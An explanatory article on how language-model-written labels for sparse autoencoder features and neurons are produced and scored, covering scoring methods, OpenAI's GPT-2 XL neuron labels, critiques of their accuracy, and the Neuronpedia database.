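# Public databases of feature labels in AI interpretability: how labels are made, scored and trusted

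## How features get their labels and how the labels are scored

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's outputs by examining the numbers inside it. For large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, a common method splits the model's internal activity into a very large number of parts called features and gives each one a label, which is a short description in ordinary language. A label may be as simple as "plural nouns". Google DeepMind (2025) illustrated its own tools with a feature labelled "Online scams and fraudulent emails", alongside a picture that shades words such as "defrauding" according to how strongly the feature responds to them.

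Other language models write most of these labels, which are stored in public databases. The main one is Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a feature and read what it supposedly represents.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single unit in a layer is called a neuron. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model often has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept is therefore spread across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. If that is right, researchers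 should look for directions, which are weighted mixtures of neurons that become active when a particular concept is present.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It has two halves. The encoder turns the model's activations at one token, a vector $x$ with $n$ entries, into a much longer vector $f$ with $M$ entries. The decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation of $x$. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the two steps as

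$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$, and the function $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero. Each entry $f_i$ of $f$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is that feature's direction. The second equation expands to $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_M d_M$, so the SAE rebuilds the model's activity as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. The $M$ features together are the SAE's dictionary.

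Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the nonzero entries of $f$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each one is penalized. The dictionary is called "sparse" because this penalty favors an $f$ with few nonzero entries. In *Gemma Scope 2*, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), the dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million features, with a target of 10 to 150 active at any one token.

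Training an SAE favours accurate reconstruction from a few features at a time, and no term in the loss depends on what a feature means. Researchers hope that features found this way will match concepts people can name, but a given feature may not. The trained SAE contains only numbers, so a person or a program has to examine the text on which a feature is active and label it.

There are now too many features for people to label by hand. The main release of Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, although Lieberum and colleagues expect many of the features to overlap. At one minute per feature, which is barely enough time to read the evidence, labelling them all would take one person 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work.

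### The explain-then-score loop

The automated alternative goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* had OpenAI's GPT-4 label the neurons of the older GPT-2 and then grade the labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, rebuilt the procedure for SAE features in an open-source library, first called sae-auto-interp and later delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, call delphi the current standard for labelling. Chen (2026) reports in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that Neuronpedia's server still runs a modified copy of the earlier version. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that this label-and-grade procedure also supplies most of the evidence on whether SAE features are interpretable at all.

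The fullest account of the labelling and scoring loop is in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), the paper that accompanies delphi. The software first runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE and records where each feature is active and how strongly. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text. In one dictionary of 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15 per cent were never active in that sample, and a feature with no examples cannot be labelled. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1 per cent.

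To label a feature, the software picks stored snippets in which the feature is active, marks the active tokens, and asks a language model, the explainer, to describe briefly what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the strength of each active token listed after its snippet. Their prompt includes a demonstration in which the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". In this basic form, the explainer gets no text on which the feature is inactive and no information about how the feature affects the model's output.

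A feature's label depends heavily on which snippets the software picks. The simplest choice is the top-activating examples, the ones with the strongest response. For one feature, these led the explainer to write a label about buffers, things that separate or protect one thing from another. A sample from the whole range of activations, including weak ones, also contained "buffs" and "Buffy", so the explainer wrote a broader label that covered them. The broader label was right on about 93 per cent of test snippets, compared with about 74 per cent for the narrower one. For another feature, the top examples worked better. They produced a clear label about food and leftovers that was right 89 per cent of the time, while the wider sample produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that did barely better than chance. On average the wider samples did somewhat better, and Paulo and colleagues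 recommend them, but neither method is reliable for every feature.

A scorer, also a language model, then receives the label and some snippets that the explainer has not seen. It has to predict from the label alone where the feature is active. The software has the true activations, so it can grade the prediction automatically, and this grade is the label's score. The explainer and scorer may be the same model, as in most of these experiments, which used Llama 3.1 70B for both. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is more careful. It uses two models from different companies, each of which writes labels and tests the other's, and it takes the snippets for writing and testing from separate sets of articles.

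### Five ways to grade a prediction

**Simulation** is the original method. The scorer predicts a number for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}$ and the real ones $a$, taken over all tokens $t$ of all snippets $s$ together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

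A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relation. For example, an invented feature that responds to citrus fruit might have true activations of 0, 0, 0, 6 and 2 on the five tokens of "a glass of orange juice". If the scorer predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.94. The predicted 10 is too high, but correlation ignores scale. If the scorer instead puts the 10 on "juice", the correlation drops to 0.09, although the guess is only one token off and the label may be good.

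Simulation thus penalizes predictions at the wrong position, but it can give a high score to a label that is too broad. EleutherAI described this weakness in a July 2024 post, using the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer given the label "the word stop" can mark every "stop" and still reach a high correlation, because the test contains few cases of "stop" in other contexts.

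**Detection** asks for less. The scorer reads whole snippets, five at a time in Paulo and colleagues' version, and returns 1 for each that it expects to activate the feature and 0 for each that it does not. A usual grade is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active snippets marked 1}}{\text{all active snippets}} + \frac{\text{inactive snippets marked 0}}{\text{all inactive snippets}}\right)$$

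Guessing scores 0.5 on average. Some papers use the same name for a different score, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen active snippet ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. Detection doesn't measure whether a label identifies the right token. If the citrus feature's examples came mostly from recipes, the label "recipes" could score well.

In **fuzzing**, the scorer sees snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In about half the cases, the wrong tokens are marked. Fuzzing has the opposite weakness to detection, because a label can score well by naming the right sort of word while missing the context that matters. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, a label about verbs that "link a subject to additional information", typically in formal or descriptive writing, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and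 0.43 on detection. The scorer could see that the label fitted when "is" was marked, but without the mark it couldn't tell which of the many sentences containing "is" the label described. Fuzzing can also be too easy. A label about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part of the address the feature responds to. When EleutherAI inspected individual features by hand in 2024, it also found that the scorer was very poor at recognising wrongly marked examples.

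**Embedding** scoring uses a small model to convert the label and every snippet into vectors, instead of having a scorer read the snippets and answer. The software ranks the snippets by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the label's, and the score is the AUROC of that ranking. This is fast enough to test a large part of a feature's range, but it measures similarity of topic. For example, one feature was active on the word "plus" and had a label about logical operators and conjunctions. The label scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence about the cost of a unit "plus installation" has little overall similarity to a description of conjunctions.

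All four of these methods test whether a label predicts the text on which a feature is active. **Intervention** scoring tests whether it predicts what the feature does. The software has the model continue a prompt $x$ twice, once normally and once with the feature artificially strengthened. A scorer model then computes how probable the label $z$ is as a description of each continuation, and the score is the average gain:

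$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\log p(z \mid i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\log p(z \mid g)\Big]$$

Here $G(x)$ stands for the model's normal continuations and $G_I(x)$ for those produced under the intervention. A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe, so comparisons are fair only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues set the strength by how much the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

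The argument for this method is based on features such as one in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B. Strengthening it makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text on which it is active follows no simple pattern, and its detection score was 0.6. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, which suggests that some apparently meaningless features just have the wrong kind of label. However, an intervention score doesn't measure when the feature is active in ordinary text. It also captures only effects that appear quickly (within eight new tokens in these experiments), and almost all features in early layers scored low.

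### What the scores agree on, and what they cost

The scoring methods test different things, so the same label can score well on one and badly on another. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing, 0.44 between simulation and detection, and 0.28 between simulation and embedding. They also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels fitted particular snippets. Fuzzing correlated best with those ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation and detection at about 0.6 and embedding at 0.32. This is decent evidence that fuzzing, simulation and detection measure something a human reader would recognise as fit. It is weaker evidence that they catch labels that are too broad, because a rater who looks at one snippet at a time has little chance to notice this.

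The labels do carry information. In the same experiments, the typical label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while randomly assigned labels scored 0.51 on both. Labels that a person wrote for 100 of the features did no better than the automatic ones on either test, but they scored higher on simulation (0.36 against 0.29). Researchers have not agreed on a standard for these scores. McDougall and colleagues, who graded the features of Gemma Scope 2 with a form of detection and no human raters, note that there is still no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

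Cost strongly influenced which scores came into general use. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best commercial models. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Paulo and colleagues later reported the cost of each scoring method for 100,000 features with 100 test snippets each. With Llama as the scorer, detection cost $588 and fuzzing $676. Simulation cost $3,600 or $18,700, depending on whether the scorer could predict all tokens in one pass. Embedding cost about $50. At the time, writing labels cost only $200 per million features, while scoring them by detection cost $5,880 per million, nearly thirty times as much. A fixed budget could therefore produce far more labels than it could check by detection.

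### A worked example

The invented citrus feature shows how a score is calculated and how easily it can change. The table lists ten test snippets, the feature's highest activation in each, and a scorer's detection verdicts under three labels.

| Snippet | Activation | "citrus fruit" | "fruit" | "lemons" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| squeeze half a lemon over the fish | 8.1 | yes | yes | yes |
| a glass of orange juice | 6.0 | yes | yes | no |
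| grapefruit can interfere with some medicines | 4.9 | yes | yes | no |
| marmalade sandwiches in his suitcase | 1.3 | no | yes | no |
| peel the apples and slice them | 0 | no | yes | no |
| bananas ripen faster in a paper bag | 0 | no | yes | no |
| the builders mixed lime with sand | 0 | no | no | no |
| the last train was late again | 0 | no | no | no |
| she appealed against the ruling | 0 | no | no | no |
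| install the update and restart | 0 | no | no | no |
| **Balanced accuracy** | | **0.875** | **0.833** | **0.625** |

With the label "citrus fruit", the scorer correctly identifies three of the four active snippets and all six inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is (3/4 + 6/6) / 2 = 0.875. It misses the marmalade snippet, where the feature is only weakly active. Its plain accuracy would be 0.9, but a scorer that answered "no" every time would still get 0.6 on that measure, because most of the snippets are inactive. That scorer's balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

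The broader label "fruit" correctly matches the marmalade but wrongly matches the apples and bananas, so it scores (4/4 + 4/6) / 2 = 0.833. It has perfect recall, since it matches every active snippet, but poor precision, since a third of the snippets it matches are inactive. "Lemons" has perfect precision but poor recall, and scores (1/4 + 6/6) / 2 = 0.625.

"Citrus fruit", the best label, scores highest here only because two of the inactive snippets happen to be about fruit. If a weather report and a football result replaced the apples and bananas, "citrus fruit" would stay at 0.875, and the vaguer labels "fruit" and "food" would beat it with scores of 1.0. This is close to what usually happens, because most features are active on less than a thousandth of all text, and inactive snippets drawn at random will almost never be about anything close to the concept. The choice of active snippets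 also affects the score. A test restricted to top-activating examples would leave out the marmalade, and "citrus fruit" would then rise from 0.875 to 1.0.

The remedy is to deliberately include near misses. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the guide to the delphi library, describes an option that searches for inactive snippets similar in meaning to the active ones, and a version of the explainer that is given some of them before it writes the label. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the harder test uses up to 50 inactive snippets on which a feature with a similar direction is active. Without such cases, a score is little evidence of whether a label is too broad. A careful label can even score lower than a crude one. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that, for a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a researcher's description that covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" scored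 59 per cent on detection, while delphi's label, which mentioned only "so far", scored 97.5 per cent.

### Labels as epistemic infrastructure

Errors of this kind matter because many researchers rely on public labels to tell them what a feature means before they look at the feature itself. For example, Hussein and colleagues built a map of 16,384 Gemma Scope features in which each feature is a point. Readers can move the cursor over a point to see its label, or use a search box to check whether the dictionary has a feature for a given concept. But the search matches only the words of the labels. If the explainer called the citrus feature "recipes", a researcher who searches for "citrus" will not find it and will conclude that the dictionary has no such feature.

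## OpenAI's labels for every neuron in GPT-2 XL

OpenAI published the first large public set of machine-written labels on 9 May 2023. The release, by Bills and colleagues, included a label and a score for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model whose 1.5 billion parameters made it small by 2023 standards. Until then, researchers had mostly inspected neurons by hand, which OpenAI thought would be hard to do for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. It wanted an automatic method that would improve as the labelling models did, and hoped eventually to detect problems such as dishonesty inside a model.

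### How GPT-4 labelled and scored the neurons

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of these neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI's team chose what to show GPT-4. The team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training text through the model. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activations and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each with its activation beside it.

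Bills and colleagues found that using more than five excerpts hardly helped and that weaker activations lowered the scores, according to Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*. Lee and colleagues replaced the awkward list with ordinary text followed by the most active words, which cut the prompt by more than half. Scores stayed low, so the format was not the main problem either. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it went from 0.121 to 0.124, which is not a significant difference.

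GPT-4 also scored each label by simulation on ten excerpts, five top-activating and five random. The mix was a compromise, because most neurons are rarely active and a purely random sample would contain few activations to predict.

The average score was about 0.15. Scores fell in later layers, and Lee and colleagues found that the thousand best-scoring neurons were mostly in early ones. OpenAI said that the "vast majority" of its labels scored poorly. Just over 1,700 labels, or 0.6 per cent, reached 0.8, and OpenAI described most of these well-explained neurons as "not very interesting". Even the low average may overstate the labels' quality. In Chen's 2026 reanalysis of 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, a rule that did not use the label outscored GPT-4, although another scorer did far worse with shuffled labels than with the real ones.

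Contractors also wrote labels. Theirs were better than GPT-4's, but Pichat and colleagues report that they scored low too. A low score may therefore mean that the neuron has no short description, or that the simulator made poor use of a good label, rather than that GPT-4 missed something a person would have seen. In the class notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that GPT-4 was still worse than people at simulating neurons, but that people tended to prefer the labels with higher scores.

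OpenAI said a score of 0.8 meant that, "according to GPT-4", the label accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey published a few months later, omits both qualifications and reports that the high-scoring explanations account for most of the neurons' behavior. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested this much stronger claim later that year.

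### Does the neuron respond to what the label names?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took each label as a claim about all text. If $a(q)$ is the neuron's activation on a string $q$, and $S_E$ is the set of strings that fit the label $E$, the claim is

$$a(q) > 0 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad q \in S_E$$

If the label is correct, the neuron should be active on everything the label names and on nothing else. They tested 300 neurons drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8, so these were among the labels that GPT-4's own scoring had rated highest.

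The researchers used separate test sentences for each half of the claim. For the first half, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and wrote a sentence using each one. For the second, the researchers searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fitted the label. The researchers checked the results by hand, found more than 95 per cent of the sentences valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

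The neurons were active on only 64 per cent of the strings that their labels named (the precision). The labels covered only 50 per cent of the strings on which the neurons were active (the recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. It was 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons, so the labels do carry information about their neurons, though they are often wrong or incomplete.

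Higher scores from GPT-4 did not indicate better labels either, as the scores' correlation with F1 was −0.1. But all 300 labels had scored between 0.8 and 1, and even a useful score might show little correlation within such a narrow range. The result is a good reason not to prefer a label that scored 0.95 to one that scored 0.85, but it is not evidence against preferring one that scored 0.85 to one that scored 0.15.

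The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero, however weak, whereas OpenAI had claimed only to describe the strongest responses. It also depends on how GPT-3.5 interprets the labels, many of which are vague. More than 30 per cent of them contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not include question marks. Some of the measured error must come from the low threshold and the vague labels, but these can't explain the many neurons that were active on text with no clear relation to the label.

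### Does the model use the neuron for that concept?

A label could pass this first test without describing what the neuron does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences. The label "full stops" would predict its activity equally well in either case.

Bills and colleagues did have a way of bringing the model's output into the score, which they called ablation scoring. As Atkinson and Feucht set it out, the software replaces the neuron's real activations with those predicted from the label and measures how much the model's output changes:

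$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal next-token probabilities on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the predicted activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. AvgJSD, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A score of 1 means that the predicted activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 means that they are no better than using the average everywhere. Ablation scoring took a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable proxy. Even ablation scoring only shows whether the predictions are close enough to preserve the output, not what the neuron contributes.

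Huang and colleagues tested this more directly with an interchange intervention. Suppose a neuron is labeled "years". The model first reads "The year after 2000 is", and the software records the neuron's activation. The model then reads "The year after 2023 is", but the software replaces the neuron's activation with the recorded value. If the model relies on this neuron for the year, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, it does not rely on the neuron for the year in this task.

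They applied the method to groups of neurons because many neurons had similar labels. Six concepts (numbers, verbs, places, people's names, expressions of time and plurals) covered about 80,000 labels, or 27 per cent of the dataset. For each concept they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense, and made 256 pairs of prompts for each task. They swapped the activations of a growing share of the neurons, from 1 per cent to all of them, starting with those whose labels scored best for the concept. For comparison, they also chose neurons at random and by how closely their activations correlated with the relevant words in the test prompts.

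On most tasks, including those involving places, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels changed the output no more than neurons chosen at random. The one exception was numbers, where the labels did better than random choice but far worse than direct correlation. Some neurons did matter, but the labels were little help in finding them. Swapping all the neurons changed the answers, and in the first layer, the fifth with the highest correlations accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

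However, both prompts in a pair contain an example of the concept, so to pass the test, the neurons have to encode which specific year or place is mentioned. A neuron that only registers that some year is present would fail, although "years" would be a good label for it. The results are therefore strong evidence against using these labels to decide which neurons to change, but weaker evidence that the labels are false. Huang and colleagues also accept that a neuron might pass the test on a task they did not try.

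### The "days of the week" neuron

GPT-4 labeled one neuron in the first test "days of the week", a label that scored well but was wrong. Huang and colleagues found that the neuron was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and that the days it missed had no "on" before them. It seems to respond to something like the object of "on" in certain phrases, and weekdays are one common case.

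If the top excerpts are full of phrases like "on Monday", the label predicts the strongest activations very well. The random excerpts will often contain no weekday without "on", and no "on Google" either, so nothing counts against it. Huang and colleagues work through the arithmetic with an invented neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label names is wrong. If a share $p$ of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts reveals the mistake is

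$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the mistake will go unnoticed 99.5 per cent of the time, and the label can get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues do not report an intervention on the weekday neuron alone, but such an intervention would probably fail. One of their tasks asks the model for the day after a given day. If the neuron's activation is much the same for "on Monday" as for "on Thursday", copying it from one prompt to the other will not change the answer. They found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect.

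Some other labels named only one of two opposites that activated the neuron. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" was about as active on "major" and "drastic" as on "minor", so it may respond to the size of a change in either direction. Among 100 labels whose neurons were also active on other text, at least six had this problem. In most of the errors, the extra text was unrelated to the label but formed a coherent group of its own, as expected under the superposition hypothesis.

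### How much of this is the fault of neurons?

In OpenAI's defense, neurons are hard to label because most are polysemantic. Paulo and colleagues argue for using SAE features for this reason, and Huang and colleagues themselves doubt that single neurons are the right unit of analysis.

Bills and colleagues also had evidence that the low scores for neurons were not all due to weak labelling. They started from random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 label each one, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched those predicted from the label, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. Some of that gain comes from changing the direction to suit the label, but the result shows that GPT-4 could describe a direction well when it was describable.

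The reply works best for errors of recall. If most of the unexplained activity comes from unrelated concepts that share a neuron, an SAE that separates them should produce features whose labels miss less. Researchers still dispute how well SAEs separate concepts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that SAE features have often done worse than supervised methods on tasks with known answers, and cites a finding that two SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

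The reply does much less to address the other errors. A sample with no near misses will hide an over-broad label for a feature just as it would for a neuron. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* labelling method is a modified version of OpenAI's and is still based on lists of tokens and activations. Correlation also remains in use. *NeuronScope* (2026), a newer method for labelling neurons, uses it to grade labels and calls the result "faithfulness", the word Huang and colleagues had used for agreement with how the model actually works. And even with an SAE, a description of the text that activates a feature doesn't explain what the feature does, which is the only sensible way to describe some features.

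## Neuronpedia, from labelling game to shared database

Neuronpedia started from the neuron labels that OpenAI had published as one finished set, and it is still growing. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, set up the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, the smallest model in the GPT-2 family. He used OpenAI's data and code and got informal advice from William Saunders, a co-author of OpenAI's paper.

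### The labelling game

At first, Lin wanted the public to write the labels. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes the result as a full role-playing game, with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. In one mode, players read the text that activated a neuron and wrote a label for it. In another, they judged whether existing labels were accurate and earned a currency for buying hats. Players needed no technical knowledge. Lin hoped to collect enough scored labels to train a model that could label neurons accurately.

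By the time Lin released version 1.0, test players had written more than 3,000 labels, and over half of them had scored higher than GPT-4's. The total later passed 10,000, and about half of those scored higher than GPT-4's. Taken at face value, this means amateurs could label neurons about as well as the best model of the time, which would fit OpenAI's finding that its contractors wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

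But the scores came from OpenAI's simulation method. Lin considered this one of the game's most significant flaws, because the method often failed to account for context. Suppose a neuron's strongest activations are all on "cat", in phrases such as "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best label is "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" would often get a higher score. As with EleutherAI's "stop" example, the test text probably contained few counterexamples, in this case cats without a color. The longer label may also have led the simulator to wrongly predict activity on "blue" or "white". Players apparently saw their scores immediately, so they could learn to leave context out of their labels.

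The comparison with GPT-4 therefore shows which labels worked better for the simulator, and those were not always the more accurate ones. Players had also verified more than 2,000 labels by hand. Their verdicts would have been a useful second check, but Lin had not yet connected them to the scores when version 1.0 came out.

### The turn to sparse autoencoders

During the game, the site already had about 3,000 SAE features from outside researchers. Lin found them less polysemantic than neurons. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, then trained an SAE for every layer of GPT-2 small. Each had 24,576 features, nearly 300,000 in total. In early 2024 Lin closed the game on Bloom's advice and rebuilt the site around SAEs.

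Lin said the change was made because the game served only one part of one research question. Scale was another argument for it, since all the labels players ever wrote would have covered about one in thirty of Bloom's features. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the features instead, and Lin and Bloom admitted at the time that the results were not very good yet. They modelled the new site on the large shared databases of genetic data that biologists rely on.

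Neuronpedia became open source on 31 March 2025. Lin said its public data exceeded four terabytes and included over 60 million features and similar items from 11 models, over 50 million labels and over 3 billion activations. By late 2026 the site listed 40 models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and more than five terabytes of data. Its supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic. It also hosts some of Anthropic's research tools.

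Neuronpedia has also brought back neurons. On 9 November 2026 its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million "community explanations". *Introduction*, the front page of Neuronpedia's documentation, now gives the total as ten models and credits the labels to "community researchers". "Community" refers to who supplied the labels; language models presumably wrote most of them, given how many there are. Even if every label belongs to a different neuron, only about 15 per cent of the neurons have one.

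### What a feature page shows

Each feature has its own page, with an address made up of the model, the SAE and the feature's number. The page for feature 2995 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small is more complete than most because one of its labels has a score.

This page has two labels at the top left, where visitors see them first. GPT-4o mini wrote "structured data formats or code snippets", which has an average score of 89 out of 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "pieces of code or structured text", which is marked "No Scores". A line under each label names the explainer and the labelling method, which in both cases is the modified version of OpenAI's. The first label also has the note "Triggered by @bot", which presumably means an automated account requested it.

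Further down, the page lists the output tokens that the feature makes less likely and those it makes more likely (the top logits). All ten top logits contain a closing brace, as in "})" and "}}}". The page then gives the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active. Here it is 0.069 per cent, or about seven tokens in ten thousand. The top-activating examples are at the bottom, under a button for testing the feature on new text and another for strengthening it while the model generates text.

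A visitor who reads only the label will conclude that the feature relates to code in general. The top logits suggest a narrower role, helping the model close a brace, which neither label mentions. If the score of 89 comes from fuzzing, it can't reflect this role either.

Feature 118 in the same SAE has a similar gap. Neuronpedia gives it the label "references to time, numerical data, and structured lists", with a score of 75, but all ten tokens in its top logits contain an opening parenthesis.

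### How many labels have a score

Most labels have no score. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, an older guide to these pages, mentions only that "some" do. The best evidence on how many comes from Chen, who searched the site for stored fuzzing runs, which are records of a scorer's verdicts on one label. Only one SAE had many of them, Bloom's for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Of the first 1,200 features in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 12 (1 per cent) had a run. Chen also searched 21 other dictionaries and 3,000 more Gemma Scope features, and found only one run that could be used as new test data.

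Even the 1 per cent may be too high for Gemma Scope as a whole, because people trying out the site tend to start with low-numbered features. For example, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, a page about one labelling method, lists recent labels for features 0, 1, 3 and 6 of one SAE. But Chen looked for fuzzing runs, so these counts would miss any label with only a detection score.

Scoring takes much more compute than labelling, which is a likely reason for the gap. Every label in OpenAI's release came with a score, so readers could at least ignore the lowest-scoring ones.

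The scores that do exist can rest on very little text. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, the standard fuzzing test uses 100 active and 100 inactive snippets. The runs that Chen studied for GPT-2 small used 20 active snippets and only five inactive ones, so one wrong verdict on an inactive snippet moves the score by ten points out of 100.

The page for feature 126458 in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B is more typical. Neuronpedia shows one label, "various elements and attributes of software package documentation", with no score and no comments. The top logits are for fragments such as "ENCH" and "argout", which have no obvious connection with the label, although the feature's effect on them is very small. To judge the label, a visitor has to read the top examples.

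### Votes and rival labels

Visitors can vote on a label, comment on the feature, add their own label or choose a language model to write a new one. A vote is one person's opinion, while a score comes from a language model's predictions. If a feature has several labels, the page shows them together, and they sometimes conflict.

Neuronpedia's pages on the modified OpenAI method and the newer *np_max-act-logits* method each list recent labels from different explainers. The table combines examples from these lists with two features of GPT-2 small, one with a pair of Neuronpedia labels that differ and one with a pair that agree.

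| Feature | Explainer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, layer 6, no. 3553 | GPT-4o mini | "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations" |
| | GPT-4o | "names of places or locations" |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 0, no. 1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | "con" |
| | GPT-4.1 nano | "science/tech" |
| GPT-2 small, layer 9, no. 496 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | "internet links or technical terms" |
| | GPT-4o mini | "references to technical specifications and product details" |
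| GPT-2 small, layer 9, no. 8580 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | "mentions of the name 'Lin' with varying importance based on activation levels" |
| | GPT-4o mini | "mentions of the name 'Lin'" |
| Gemma 2B, layer 6, no. 471 | GPT-4o mini | "financial terms related to credit ratings" |
| | GPT-4o | "terms and phrases related to credit ratings and financial assessments by agencies" |

The two labels for feature 3553 can't both be right, and neither fits the snippet beside them, which is part of a citation of the journal *Science of the Total Environment*. The labels for feature 1 of Gemma 2 2B could both be partly right. Its snippet is about a study population that researchers "non-consecutively included", so one label seems to be based on part of a word and the other on the subject. The labels for the name "Lin" and for credit ratings agree, but this is only mildly reassuring, because the explainers used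 the same method and therefore the same kind of evidence.

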